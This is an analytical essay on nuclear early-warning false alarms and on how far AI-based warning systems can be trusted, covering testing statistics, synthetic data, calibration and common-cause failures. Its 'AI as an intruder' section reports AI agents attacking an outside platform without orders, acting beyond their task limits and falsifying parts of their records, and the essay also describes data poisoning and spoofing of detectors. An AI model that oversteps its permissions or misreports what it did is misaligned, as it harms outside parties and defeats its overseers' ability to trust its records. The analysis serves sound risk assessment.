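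On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the crews. To them the rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine, possibly a single one meant to blind Russian radar before a larger attack. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a launch and conferred with his military chiefs. According to a 1997 *Scientific American* article by Blair and two colleagues, officers took about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was heading out to sea, a few minutes before the deadline for a response.

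Some Russian specialists doubt that anyone in Moscow seriously considered launching, because relations with the United States were good and a war was unlikely to start with a single rocket. Even if they are right, a correct detection of a harmless object went further up the chain of command than the false warning of hundreds of missiles had in 1979. The alarm arose because a letter announcing the launch had not reached the radar crew, not because any machine had malfunctioned.

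### RYaN: surveillance that found what it looked for

All these alarms were over in minutes, but RYaN, a Soviet programme named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, ran for years. According to the CIA (1997), Soviet intelligence services went on alert in 1981 to watch for American preparations for a surprise attack. Brian Morra, interviewed on SpyCast (2026), says the premise was that the West was going to strike first, and officers abroad had to find out when and where.

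Moscow sent its intelligence stations lists of possible signs of an attack to report. The Wilson Center Digital Archive has published a KGB catalogue of such indicators from November 1984. In London, the signs included lights on late in government offices and unusual activity at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow took the reports as confirmation.

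Those reports could all have been true, since lights do burn late in ministries. But if ten stations report lit windows because they were all ordered to look for them, their agreement is little stronger as evidence than a single report. The same applies to two sensors read by one faulty program. There was no comparable channel for reporting to Moscow the signs that life in London was going on as usual.

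The KGB also put a computer model into service in 1979. PFIAB describes a database of 40,000 weighted elements, drawn from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered fresh data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The model fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. The experts considered the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike at 60, though they preferred 70. They considered it dangerously inferior at 40, and by 1984 the score was 45.

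The KGB may have calculated the score correctly but misinterpreted it. Its analysts assumed that a United States with decisive superiority might attack, so they treated a measure of relative strength as a forecast of American intentions. If Soviet output fell or American technology improved, the score dropped and war seemed more likely, even if American plans had not changed. PFIAB suggests that Soviet leaders may have found such a score persuasive because nearly all of them had trained as engineers.

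The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, reportedly received monthly reports based on the model, but what it did with them is unknown. PFIAB found no link between the model and any military plan. East German intelligence, which worked with the KGB on RYaN, also had doubts. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) quotes its foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, warning that Soviet computer projects tended not to be implemented. According to Unredacted (2014), the East German files also record funding for 300 new KGB posts to run RYaN and a worry about a lack of "clear-headedness about the entire RYaN complex". On a revisionist reading of those files, the programme did not become operational until 1984 and may never have been fully operational.

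The date matters because of Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions. PFIAB concluded that Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid, and the CIA's study considers that view closer to the truth than the theory that they were bluffing. But the National Security Archive cites historians who complain that the literature keeps recycling "the same scanty evidence". PFIAB had access to American files but not the Politburo's, so it had much better evidence of what Soviet forces did than of what Soviet leaders believed. If the revisionists are right about RYaN, then RYaN can't have caused the reaction to Able Archer, though the fear behind it still could have.

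American analysts also made a mistake in 1984, when they declared that Soviet leaders perceived no genuine danger of imminent conflict and dismissed the talk of war as propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) found that analysts had apparently counted Soviet units as not on alert when they had no information about the units' readiness. The board wanted analysts to consider both how likely each interpretation was to be true and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. An analyst in 1984 could reasonably have doubted that Soviet leaders feared an attack and still have advised against provoking that fear.

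Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, kept the reaction to Able Archer from growing. When he learned that parts of the Soviet forces were on unusual alert, he chose not to raise the alert of Western forces. PFIAB called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". In the feedback model, he set his side's response to zero without knowing how frightened the other side might be.

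### Perimeter and the question of who decides

Soviet leaders had specific reasons to fear a surprise attack. PFIAB describes a command system so centralised that if the top leaders died before giving the order to launch, the whole arsenal would probably "sit by, helpless". Soviet leaders also believed that the Pershing II missiles NATO began deploying in late 1983 could reach Moscow in about eight minutes. The missile's range was actually too short to reach Moscow from its planned sites in West Germany.

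The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which Western writers call the Dead Hand. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. It would then measure light, radiation and shock waves to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and check whether the leadership had stopped communicating. If both conditions held, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

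The main dispute is whether those officers have a real decision to make. Soviet designers considered a machine that would retaliate with nobody left alive, as the name "Dead Hand" suggests. David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* (2009) draws on interviews with people who worked on the system, reports that the designers rejected that option and kept the officers. The National Security Archive calls the system "semi-automatic". Blair, who learned of Perimeter in the early 1990s, was uneasy that it left launch orders to so few people with so much automation around them. A crew that has lost contact with everyone, and whose instruments indicate nuclear explosions, might treat the order as a formality.

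Perimeter's current state is just as unclear. A commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system existed and was on duty, but Russia has released no documents showing how it works now.

There is a decent argument that Perimeter made the world safer. A leader who doubts a warning can switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation will follow even if the warning is true and the leader dies. That reduces L, the loss from waiting, and so weakens the case for launching on a false alarm. The system also waits for explosions, which are harder to misread than sunlight reflected off clouds. But it helps only if the leader waits, and its instruments would have to work for the first time in the middle of a nuclear war. The Soviet Union also kept it secret, so it could not deter anyone. Modern proposals to automate retaliation revive the argument, which is stronger for a system that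 waits for explosions than for one that acts on warning.

### Patriot: automation with a minute to spare

No nuclear warning system has ever led to a launch, so there is no nuclear case in which the checks failed completely. Such failures have occurred in air defence, as in Iraq in 2003, when the Patriot, an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, killed three allied airmen.

On 23 March a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Its electronic identification signal did not get through, and a Patriot battery's computer classified the jet as a radar-homing missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and only limited contact with their headquarters. They fired, killing both men aboard. British investigators found that the classification rules were too broad for the threat that Iraq posed, and that training had taught crews to react quickly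 and trust the system.

On 2 April another Patriot computer displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because radars from neighbouring batteries were interfering with each other. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander then told the battery to bring its launchers to ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as they were. The missiles hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot's warning equipment showed a hostile radar tracking him. He fired at the radar and destroyed it, but it belonged to a Patriot battery.

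In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also credited the Patriot system with doing its main job, successfully engaging nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The board added that with some 41,000 allied sorties and 60 Patriot units in the war, even a very low rate of misclassification could be expected to kill someone. Patriot crews faced a target that might hit them within a minute, a pressure that nobody handling the American nuclear alarms felt. The crews also had no separate feed to check the computer against. In the Tornado case, having a human make the decision to fire did not prevent the mistake.

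### Would an AI have believed the 1979 alarm?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin uses the 1979 false alarm to argue that any AI would miss some errors. He writes that a program told to integrate all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the alarm for a real attack. A realistic training tape would supply the same sensor readings as a real attack, so only someone able to look outside the sensor data could recognise it as a test.

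The declassified record contradicts Lin. The satellites and radars never showed an attack. The simulated data entered downstream, in NORAD's computer, and the sensor data exposed it. Whether an automated program would have caught the error depended more on where engineers connected it than on how capable it was. With access to the raw feeds, it would have received reports of hundreds of missiles from one source and none from the others, a discrepancy even a crude program could have flagged. A program that read NORAD's processed output would have been fooled, as Lin says.

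His worry does apply to two other designs. If a test injects false data at the sensors, every feed will agree and none will show that it is a test. Merging all the feeds in one program, the danger that the Jamestown Foundation raised, would remove the disagreement between feeds that exposed the false alarm in 1979. Even then, the separate feeds were incomplete. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites and the main radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four command posts, but the radars for detecting ICBMs sent data only to NORAD.

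A program would also need a rule for conflicting evidence. If one source shows an attack and the satellites show none, the satellites may be right, or an enemy may have blinded them. Officers in 1979 knew that the satellites were working. Software could also be given information from outside the sensors. In 1979, a signal wired to every display to mark a test in progress would have been enough to identify the false alarm.

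The same test gives different results for the other alarms.

| Alarm | Where the error arose | What exposed it | Was that in the sensor data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | NORAD's computer | Satellites and radars showed no missiles | Yes, in the raw feeds |
| June 1980 | The outgoing message | Empty sensor feeds, and numbers that made no sense | Yes |
| September 1983 | A satellite | Petrov's doubts, then silent radar | Only the radar, some minutes later |
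| January 1995 | A real rocket that resembled a missile | Its course took it away from Russia | Yes, after several minutes of tracking |

Petrov's belief that a real attack would be bigger is the best example of the outside knowledge Lin has in mind. It was also a guess about American plans, and it would have been wrong if the attack had opened with a few missiles aimed at command posts. A programmer could easily write his rule into software, but an enemy who learned it would know how large a first salvo could be without setting off the alarm.

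### Do complex systems fail, or do good organisations catch the failures?

Two schools of thought draw opposite lessons from the American alarms. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody planned for (complexity), and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in (tight coupling). Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

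Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and reached more hopeful conclusions. These organisations run dangerous equipment for years with remarkably few accidents. Their leaders put safety first, build in backups, train people constantly, let those closest to a problem act on it, and learn from mistakes.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare the two theories. He had expected the optimists' theory to explain that history better, but concluded that Perrow's did. Sagan argued that officials blamed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 on a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the system badly. The same errors could have had worse consequences during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

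The filler message of 1980 resembles the accidents in Perrow's book. Engineers added it as a safety measure to show that the lines were open, but its format turned a trivial fault into a report of an attack. Three days later, the search for the fault set off another alarm. Officials' confidence also proved misplaced. In March 1980 General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, reported that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition of the November alarm, but three more false alerts followed in May and June, from a different cause.

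The same incidents can also be read more optimistically. Officers recognised every error within minutes, and in 1979 and 1980 they did so using direct sensor feeds installed for that purpose. NORAD launched ten fighters in November 1979 and none in June 1980. A White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers contained the alarm of 6 June without a threat assessment conference. Afterwards NORAD changed the format of the filler message, added a display of its outgoing messages, which it previously had no way of seeing, and moved software testing to a separate site that cost $16 million. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct feeds before alerting the bombers.

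NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm, but the Air Force had refused the request for lack of funds. The organisation learned only after the accident that the computer would have prevented. Brown told Carter that the episode gave "considerable reassurance", since people had caught the error before it spread. Their catching this error is weak evidence that they would catch the next one. Brown seems to have known this, because he also warned Carter to expect another false alert from some unrelated malfunction.

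Both theories are hard to refute, because when officers catch a false alarm, Sagan can call it a near miss and an optimist can call it a safeguard working. A useful test is whether the check was there by design. The direct feeds used in 1979 were designed as a check, but Petrov's scepticism and Perroots's restraint were not. Petrov's orders were to pass the warning on. Time also matters. American officers needed up to six minutes to agree that an attack warning was false, while the Patriot crews had one minute. AI could give officers more time by detecting a mismatch between a display and the raw data sooner, provided commanders did not use the time saved to act earlier.

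### A small and secret record

These alarms are the ones that governments recorded, kept and released, so counting them gives little indication of how many there have been. The public did not learn of the alert of 28 May 1980 until 2012. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine missile, and William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, got a call at four in the morning. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), by the National Security Archive, recounts that he wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Accounts of the Soviet and Russian cases depend on memoirs, interviews and foreign intelligence. China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have published nothing comparable.

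The record also contains no real attack, so it cannot show whether officers would recognise one. Hart and Goldwater worried that if a real attack had followed a burst of bad data in June 1980, crews busy hunting for the fault might not have noticed it. Each false alarm that people rightly dismiss may also make them more likely to dismiss the next warning.

Machine learning errors would probably be harder to trace than the faults behind past false alarms. In 1980 investigators suspected a specific chip, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not get it to fail again under test. NORAD fixed the problem anyway by changing the message format so that a stray digit could no longer look like a missile. A learned classifier that misreads some rare combination of cloud, sunlight and satellite angle may have no faulty part to replace and no message format to change. Its engineers would have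 to retrain it and then test it for new errors.

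## How reliable and secure an AI warning system can be shown to be

Real attacks are so rare that almost all of a missile-warning program's alarms can be false even if its assessments are almost always correct. Suppose, for illustration, that a program assesses its sensor data once a minute, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so the program would raise about 0.5 false alarms a year. If the yearly chance of a real attack is one in a thousand and the program would detect it 99.9 per cent of the time, it would raise about 0.001 true alarms a year. The probability that a given alarm is real would then be about 0.2 per cent.

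The alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance that an attack began in that minute from about one in 526 million to about one in 527. That is ample reason to wake people up and check other sensors, but it is far below even a 50 per cent threshold for launching. Over twenty years, officers would probably deal with about ten false alarms and no real attack.

Nobody knows the yearly chance of an attack, and it changes. In a severe crisis, a leader might put the chance of an attack in the coming week at one in a hundred. The same program would raise about 0.01 false alarms in that week, so an alarm would have roughly even odds of being real. But a crisis also changes what the sensors pick up, as forces disperse and both sides fly more aircraft. If that made false alarms ten times as frequent, the probability that an alarm was real would fall to about 9 per cent.

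This problem is much smaller for detectors that look for common events. *GW-FALCON* (2026) describes a neural network that gives early warning of merging neutron stars from their gravitational waves. It raises roughly 0.01 to 0.1 false alarms a day, at least seven times as many as the hypothetical missile program, but future observatories should detect many real mergers. If they detected ten a day, about 99 per cent of the alerts would be genuine.

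### How many tests it takes

To use any of these figures, an engineer has to show that the false-alarm chance is one in a million. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−fn) when f is small. That probability drops to 5 per cent when fn is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, the engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/n. Showing a rate of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If the program fails once, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7 million.

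| Chance of a false alarm per assessment | Probability that an alarm is real | Error-free trials needed | Time needed at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.2% | 3 million | 6 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 16% | 300 million | 570 years |
| 1 in 10 billion | 95% | 30 billion | 57,000 years |

Engineers could meet the top row's requirement by replaying six years of recorded sensor data through the program, provided they had not used the same recordings to train it. The replay would take much less than six years. No archive could support the other rows, and nobody can compile the record needed to justify believing an alarm on its own.

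Even the top row depends on the trials representing the conditions in which the program will work. Six peaceful years include no nuclear crisis and cover only about half of the sun's eleven-year activity cycle, which affects how much interference sensors pick up. Simulated trials are quicker, but three million variations on a few hundred scenarios mostly test just those scenarios. Strictly, retraining also produces a different program, so the count of trials starts again from zero.

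Testing for missed attacks takes fewer trials than testing for false alarms. Showing that the program misses no more than one attack in a thousand requires it to detect about 3,000 test attacks without missing any. There are no real attacks to test it on, so all of them must be simulated.

### Training on attacks that never happened

States have recorded the heat signatures of many ballistic missile launches, as Hruby and Miller (2021) point out in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. For newer missiles with few test flights, engineers may have to supplement these recordings with signatures calculated from physical models of rocket combustion. There is very little data of any kind on warning system failures.

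The best public evidence on how well simulation can replace real data comes from a related problem, recognising military vehicles in radar images. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) trained programs entirely on simulated images of ten vehicles and tested them on real ones. They used two simulators, both developed by the French company that employs most of them. Programs trained on images from one simulator identified 80.6 per cent of the real vehicles, and those trained on images from the other identified 86.4 per cent. Training on both sets raised accuracy to 87.9 per cent. The team took its 3D vehicle models from the internet and did not adjust them to match the test images, which makes the result more believable. They also report similar results on a second set of real images that they had not seen beforehand.

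Camus and colleagues did good work on a hard problem, and many of the mistakes were understandable, such as taking a T-72 tank for a T-62. But switching simulators changed accuracy by almost six percentage points, even with the same vehicle models, surface materials and learning method. The researchers could tell which simulator was better by testing against real images, but engineers who simulated a nuclear attack in two ways would have no real images for comparison.

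Results from simulated data also tend to be fragile. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) reviews earlier attempts at the same task, including one method that scored almost 95 per cent but only 66 per cent in a slightly less favourable test. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites comparisons in which programs trained on AI-generated pictures consistently did worse than programs trained on real ones, and advises armed forces to use generated pictures only with great caution. Developers often have little choice but to use artificial data. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) describes building 20,000 artificial infrared scenes, partly because large public sets of military infrared images are scarce.

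These accuracy figures don't carry over directly to missile warning. Telling one tank from another is probably harder than noticing a rocket plume. The evidence that warning systems work also comes from simulated attacks, whether they use AI or written rules. This limitation matters more for a learned program because it has no written rules for an expert to check.

### Unfamiliar scenes

Programs often learn something other than what their designers intended. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the vehicles in a standard set of military radar images and trained a network on what remained, a thin frame of ground. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Each type of vehicle evidently had slightly different ground around it, which the network could use.

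Shaya then tried a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, this time with the vehicles visible. A network trained on images from two simple landscapes was right on 96.8 per cent of other images from those landscapes, but on only 22.8 per cent of images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. Hiding the background raised the second figure to 30.8 per cent, so the unfamiliar surroundings had caused some of the errors, a problem that testing on the familiar landscapes had not revealed.

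A missile-warning program could go wrong in a similar way. Most of the launches in its training data would be tests and space launches, which tend to come one at a time from a few known sites. The program might learn to recognise those sites, and then do badly on a launch from a submarine or from a field of silos that had never fired before.

Astronomers have found both kinds of error in a single detector. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) reports on a network that searches radio-telescope data for signals from alien civilisations. When tested on data with 15,000 artificial signals added, the network missed signals with unfamiliar shapes and flagged one family of interference about as readily as the signals it was meant to find. It also missed more signals as they got brighter, even when they were of the kind it had trained on. A simple threshold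 rule would not be expected to do this. A filter that removed the false alarms also removed the true detections.

The false alarms occurred because the network received only the readings taken while the telescope pointed at a star. The telescope alternates between pointing at the star and away from it so that astronomers can discard any signal that appears both times. The information needed to rule out the false alarms was already in the recordings, much as the raw sensor feeds that showed the 1979 alarm to be false were already reaching the command posts.

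Comparing readings over time can also expose an error. *Automating the Wildfire Detection and Scheduling Pipeline with Maneuverable Earth Observation Satellites* (2026) describes a satellite fire detector that repeatedly mistook small groups of islands and bright desert ground for fires, once with 73 per cent confidence. In the desert example, comparing successive passes removed all but the brightest false detection. A wildfire will usually still be burning at the next pass, but a warning officer may have only a few minutes of further readings to compare.

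### What a confidence score means

The fire detector's score of 73 per cent would be useful if about 73 per cent of the detections given that score were correct. Engineers call such a detector calibrated. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), engineers usually check calibration on data that resemble the training data, and calibration often fails when conditions change. A detector may then give high scores to wrong detections or low scores to correct ones. The usual repair needs labelled examples from the new conditions, and none exist for a nuclear attack.

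A score also depends on an assumption about how common attacks are. Suppose engineers train a program on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless scenes, because realistic proportions would leave it with almost no attacks to learn from. On that mixture, a score of 97 per cent may be accurate, meaning that the reading is about 32 times as likely to come from an attack as from something harmless. In service, where by the earlier assumptions an attack begins in one minute out of 526 million, the same reading would imply a probability of about one in 16 million. The correction is simple arithmetic, but it requires a figure for the chance of an attack. An officer who sees "97 per cent" on a screen may not know whether the score has been corrected.

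A radar recognition system compares each image with a library of known vehicles, and real libraries have gaps. Shaya tested the effect of such gaps by training a network on images of 30 vehicle types from two angles and another 10 types from only one. When the missing angle was 45 degrees away from the available one, the network misidentified 89.5 per cent of the images of those 10 types as one of the other 30. It did worse on them than a network trained without images of any vehicle from that angle. The network has no "unknown" output, so an analyst would see the name of a familiar vehicle, and would have good reason to trust the network because it does well on the 30 types.

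General-purpose models that answer questions about pictures also make confident mistakes. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reviewed 1,000 selected answers from such models and found that the confident errors came mostly from describing visual details that were absent or misread, although it counted any score above 0.40 as confident. This matters more for an intelligence analyst who asks a chatbot about a satellite photograph than for a dedicated missile detector.

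### Fake and tampered data

An adversary could also cause these failures deliberately. Hruby and Miller distinguish two methods, poisoning (corrupting the data a program learns from) and spoofing (feeding it misleading inputs once it is in service). In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) showed that printed patterns could sharply lower an aerial detector's confidence that a vehicle was present. However, they had full knowledge of the detector, which a foreign military would be unlikely to have.

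Fake satellite pictures mainly threaten intelligence analysis, since an outsider cannot easily insert them into a warning satellite's data link. In *TerraDiT* (2026), a very small network trained to spot the output of one image generator scored about 93 to 99 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed fakes and real pictures flagged as fake. This was an easier test than a crisis would be, because an analyst would not know which generator an enemy had used.

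In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) built a more demanding test at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. It has 18,410 images, of which 9,910 are fake or altered, and some of its trials use generators and sources of real images that were absent from the detectors' training data. Of the five detectors they tested, those trained on older collections, some with more than a million images, had learned features peculiar to those collections and did much worse on the new one. Training on the smaller but more varied set generalized better. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) adds that methods for spotting fake faces are little help, because they rely on cues such as blinking and skin texture that landscapes lack.

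A military that simulates its own training data in a closed laboratory gives outsiders fewer chances to poison the data than one that collects pictures from the internet. But the simulator then becomes a single target, and a small change to it could affect every program trained on its output.

### When two checks share a flaw

Militaries make up for unreliable alarms by requiring a second source to agree. If two channels err independently, each once in a thousand assessments, they err together once in a million. But suppose 5 per cent of each channel's errors have a cause that misleads both. Shared causes then produce 50 joint errors per million assessments (0.05 × 1/1,000), and coincidence adds just under one more, so joint errors become about fifty times as likely. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single fault that disables or misleads several supposedly independent safeguards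 at once.

Adding a third channel hardly helps if the same cause can mislead it as well. Three channels with independent errors would all err together once in a billion assessments, but the shared cause would still mislead all three in 50 of every million.

The original satellite alarm has a 0.2 per cent probability of being real. If a radar program agrees with it, and that program would wrongly confirm only one false alarm in a thousand, the probability of an attack rises to about 65 per cent. But if 5 per cent of the satellite program's false alarms come from a cause that also misleads the radar program, the probability rises only to about 4 per cent. An officer who assumed the two programs' errors were independent would then think an attack more likely than not when the odds were about 27 to 1 against it.

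Observation alone is a poor way to establish that warning channels fail independently. By the same 3/n rule, an engineer would need to see about 60 false alarms, with none shared, to conclude that the shared fraction was below 5 per cent. At one false alarm every two years, that would take more than a century. Designers therefore have to argue for independence from how they built each channel. For learned programs, that argument has to cover the sensors, the training data, the simulator and any model that both channels started from.

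Buying two different programs may not prevent shared errors. Shaya repeated the vehicle experiments with a second network, trained on about 180,000 radar images instead of ordinary photographs. It relied on the background even more than the first, and its accuracy in new landscapes was only 16.8 per cent. The two networks shared this weakness despite their different training, but Shaya did not measure how often they misidentified the same image, so the rate of joint error is unknown. Using two simulators, as Camus and colleagues did, removes some shared errors, but it improved on the better simulator by only 1.6 points, and both simulators used the same vehicle models and much of the same physics.

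### A program that can only raise doubts

The present system depends on people, who also make mistakes. *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (Rautenbach, 2022) argues that software could assess intelligence without the fear and anger that distort judgement in a crisis, but warns that it can reproduce the biases of the people who train it. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) lists more specific uses. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or detect a malfunctioning sensor. Agahi adds that recognising a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which requires political and military context that the software may lack.

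Such tools are much easier to justify if engineers keep them separable from the rest of the system. A program could run beside the existing warning software and read the same raw data. It could mark a warning as doubtful but could not raise or suppress one, and if it failed, officers could switch it off and carry on as they do today. Engineers would also have less to prove. If the program correctly marked nine out of ten false alarms as doubtful, and engineers wanted to be sure that it wrongly marked no more than 1 per cent of real attacks, they would need about 300 simulated attacks without a mistake, instead of three million trials. The simulations might still be unrepresentative, but an error would leave the original warning on the screen for officers to judge.

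Shaya proposes a safeguard of this type for radar images. The angle from which an image was taken is always known, so the system can check whether its library covers that angle and pass the image to an analyst if it does not. This does not require a better network. A warning centre could likewise check the sun's position and the health of each sensor without relying on the learned program's estimate of its own confidence.

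Keeping the tool separate from the old system takes discipline. If officers come to rely on the tool, or commanders cut the staff who used to do the checking, switching it off no longer restores the old system. Rautenbach also proposes giving leaders more time, for example by abandoning launch on warning. More time allows more independent checks, so each program's reliability matters less.

### AI as an intruder

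AI can threaten a warning system from outside even if the system contains no AI. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 700 AI agents under test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models, without being instructed to.

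Neither case tested an isolated nuclear network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI's network was small and had no staff responding to the intrusion, and that a configuration error gave the models better initial access than the institute had intended. The models' safeguards were also off. A British cyber official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* cautioned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Hugging Face is a public internet service, whereas an intruder would first have to reach an isolated military network, then deal with unfamiliar specialised equipment and people watching for intrusions.

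Isolation is incomplete, however, because software, spare parts and data still have to come in from outside. A memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, warns that AI gives attackers more ways into NC3, including poisoned training data and tampered code. Each time a learned program is retrained, a new file of perhaps millions of numbers also has to be brought in, and inspectors cannot tell by reading the numbers whether someone has altered them. Encryption is also a concern. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that the US National Security Agency called discoveries by leading AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information. The agency was speaking of digital security in general, but nuclear forces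 also need to keep their messages secret and authentic.

The July attack raises a problem that better defences would not solve. A government that finds an intruder in its warning network will ask who sent it and why, and it has usually been safe to assume that somebody sent it. If AI agents can attack without orders, investigators might correctly trace an intrusion to computers in a rival country and still be wrong to conclude that its government, or anyone else, had intended it. In a similar incident, which AISI disclosed in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), agents in one of its own tests acted against real people beyond the limits of their task.

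The rival government would find it hard to prove its innocence. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated, so even an honest government might be unable to show exactly what its agents had done. A government that had ordered an attack could also claim that its software had acted without orders. The victim would have to decide whether the attack was ordered, perhaps during a crisis and with one of its warning channels out of action.

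## Whether AI surveillance threatens the survival of nuclear forces

AI can raise nuclear risk by making a rival's missiles and submarines easier to find, even when it isn't part of any warning or launch system. A government that fears losing these weapons can send them out of their bases, let commanders fire without further orders, or plan to launch before an attack arrives. Each of these steps protects its ability to retaliate but makes a mistake or misreading more likely.

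Dispersing missile launchers from their garrisons is a natural precaution because the other side already knows where the garrisons are, but a state would also do this before attacking. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) describes an extreme version. Because this Russian missile is meant to fly for very long periods, Russia could launch it early in a crisis to keep it from being destroyed on the ground. The launch might deter an opponent, but the opponent might also take it for the start of an attack.

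Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all on submarines, has a form of delegated launch authority. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a submarine commander who concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country opens a letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. The commander can take time to be sure because the submarine is hidden, but a state that expected to lose its launchers within minutes would have to delegate to officers who didn't have that time.

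### The argument that hiding is getting harder

The political scientists Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology was making nuclear forces easier to destroy. "Counterforce" means attacking an opponent's weapons instead of its cities. States have protected their weapons by hardening them (in silos, for example), hiding them and owning many of them. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their Belfer Center policy brief based on the article, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance now. If the shots are independent, firing two warheads at each silo raises those chances to about 17 and 99 per cent.

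That change came from better guidance and navigation. AI matters more to their argument about hiding. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired about 88 Scud missiles from mobile launchers. According to the Atlantic Council (2017), allied aircraft flew about 2,400 sorties over suspected launch sites with minimal success. Lieber and Press think the United States could now do better with radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data processing, though they concede that finding mobile missiles remains "a major challenge". They want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and not cut its arsenal, since a smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets.

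Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking on the same podcast as Lalwani, made the strongest case for using AI to find launchers. The United States probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training a program to recognise them. Such a program could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search.

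### Hitting a truck that keeps moving

Suppose a satellite loses sight of a launcher that can drive at 40 km/h. Fifteen minutes later, the launcher could be anywhere within 10 km, an area of about 314 square kilometres (π × 10²). The area grows with the square of the time elapsed. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km.

| Time since last sighting | Farthest the launcher can be | Area it may be in | Warheads needed, at least |
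|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² | 2 |
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 12 |
| 24 minutes | 16 km | 804 km² | 29 |
| 60 minutes | 40 km | 5,027 km² | 178 |

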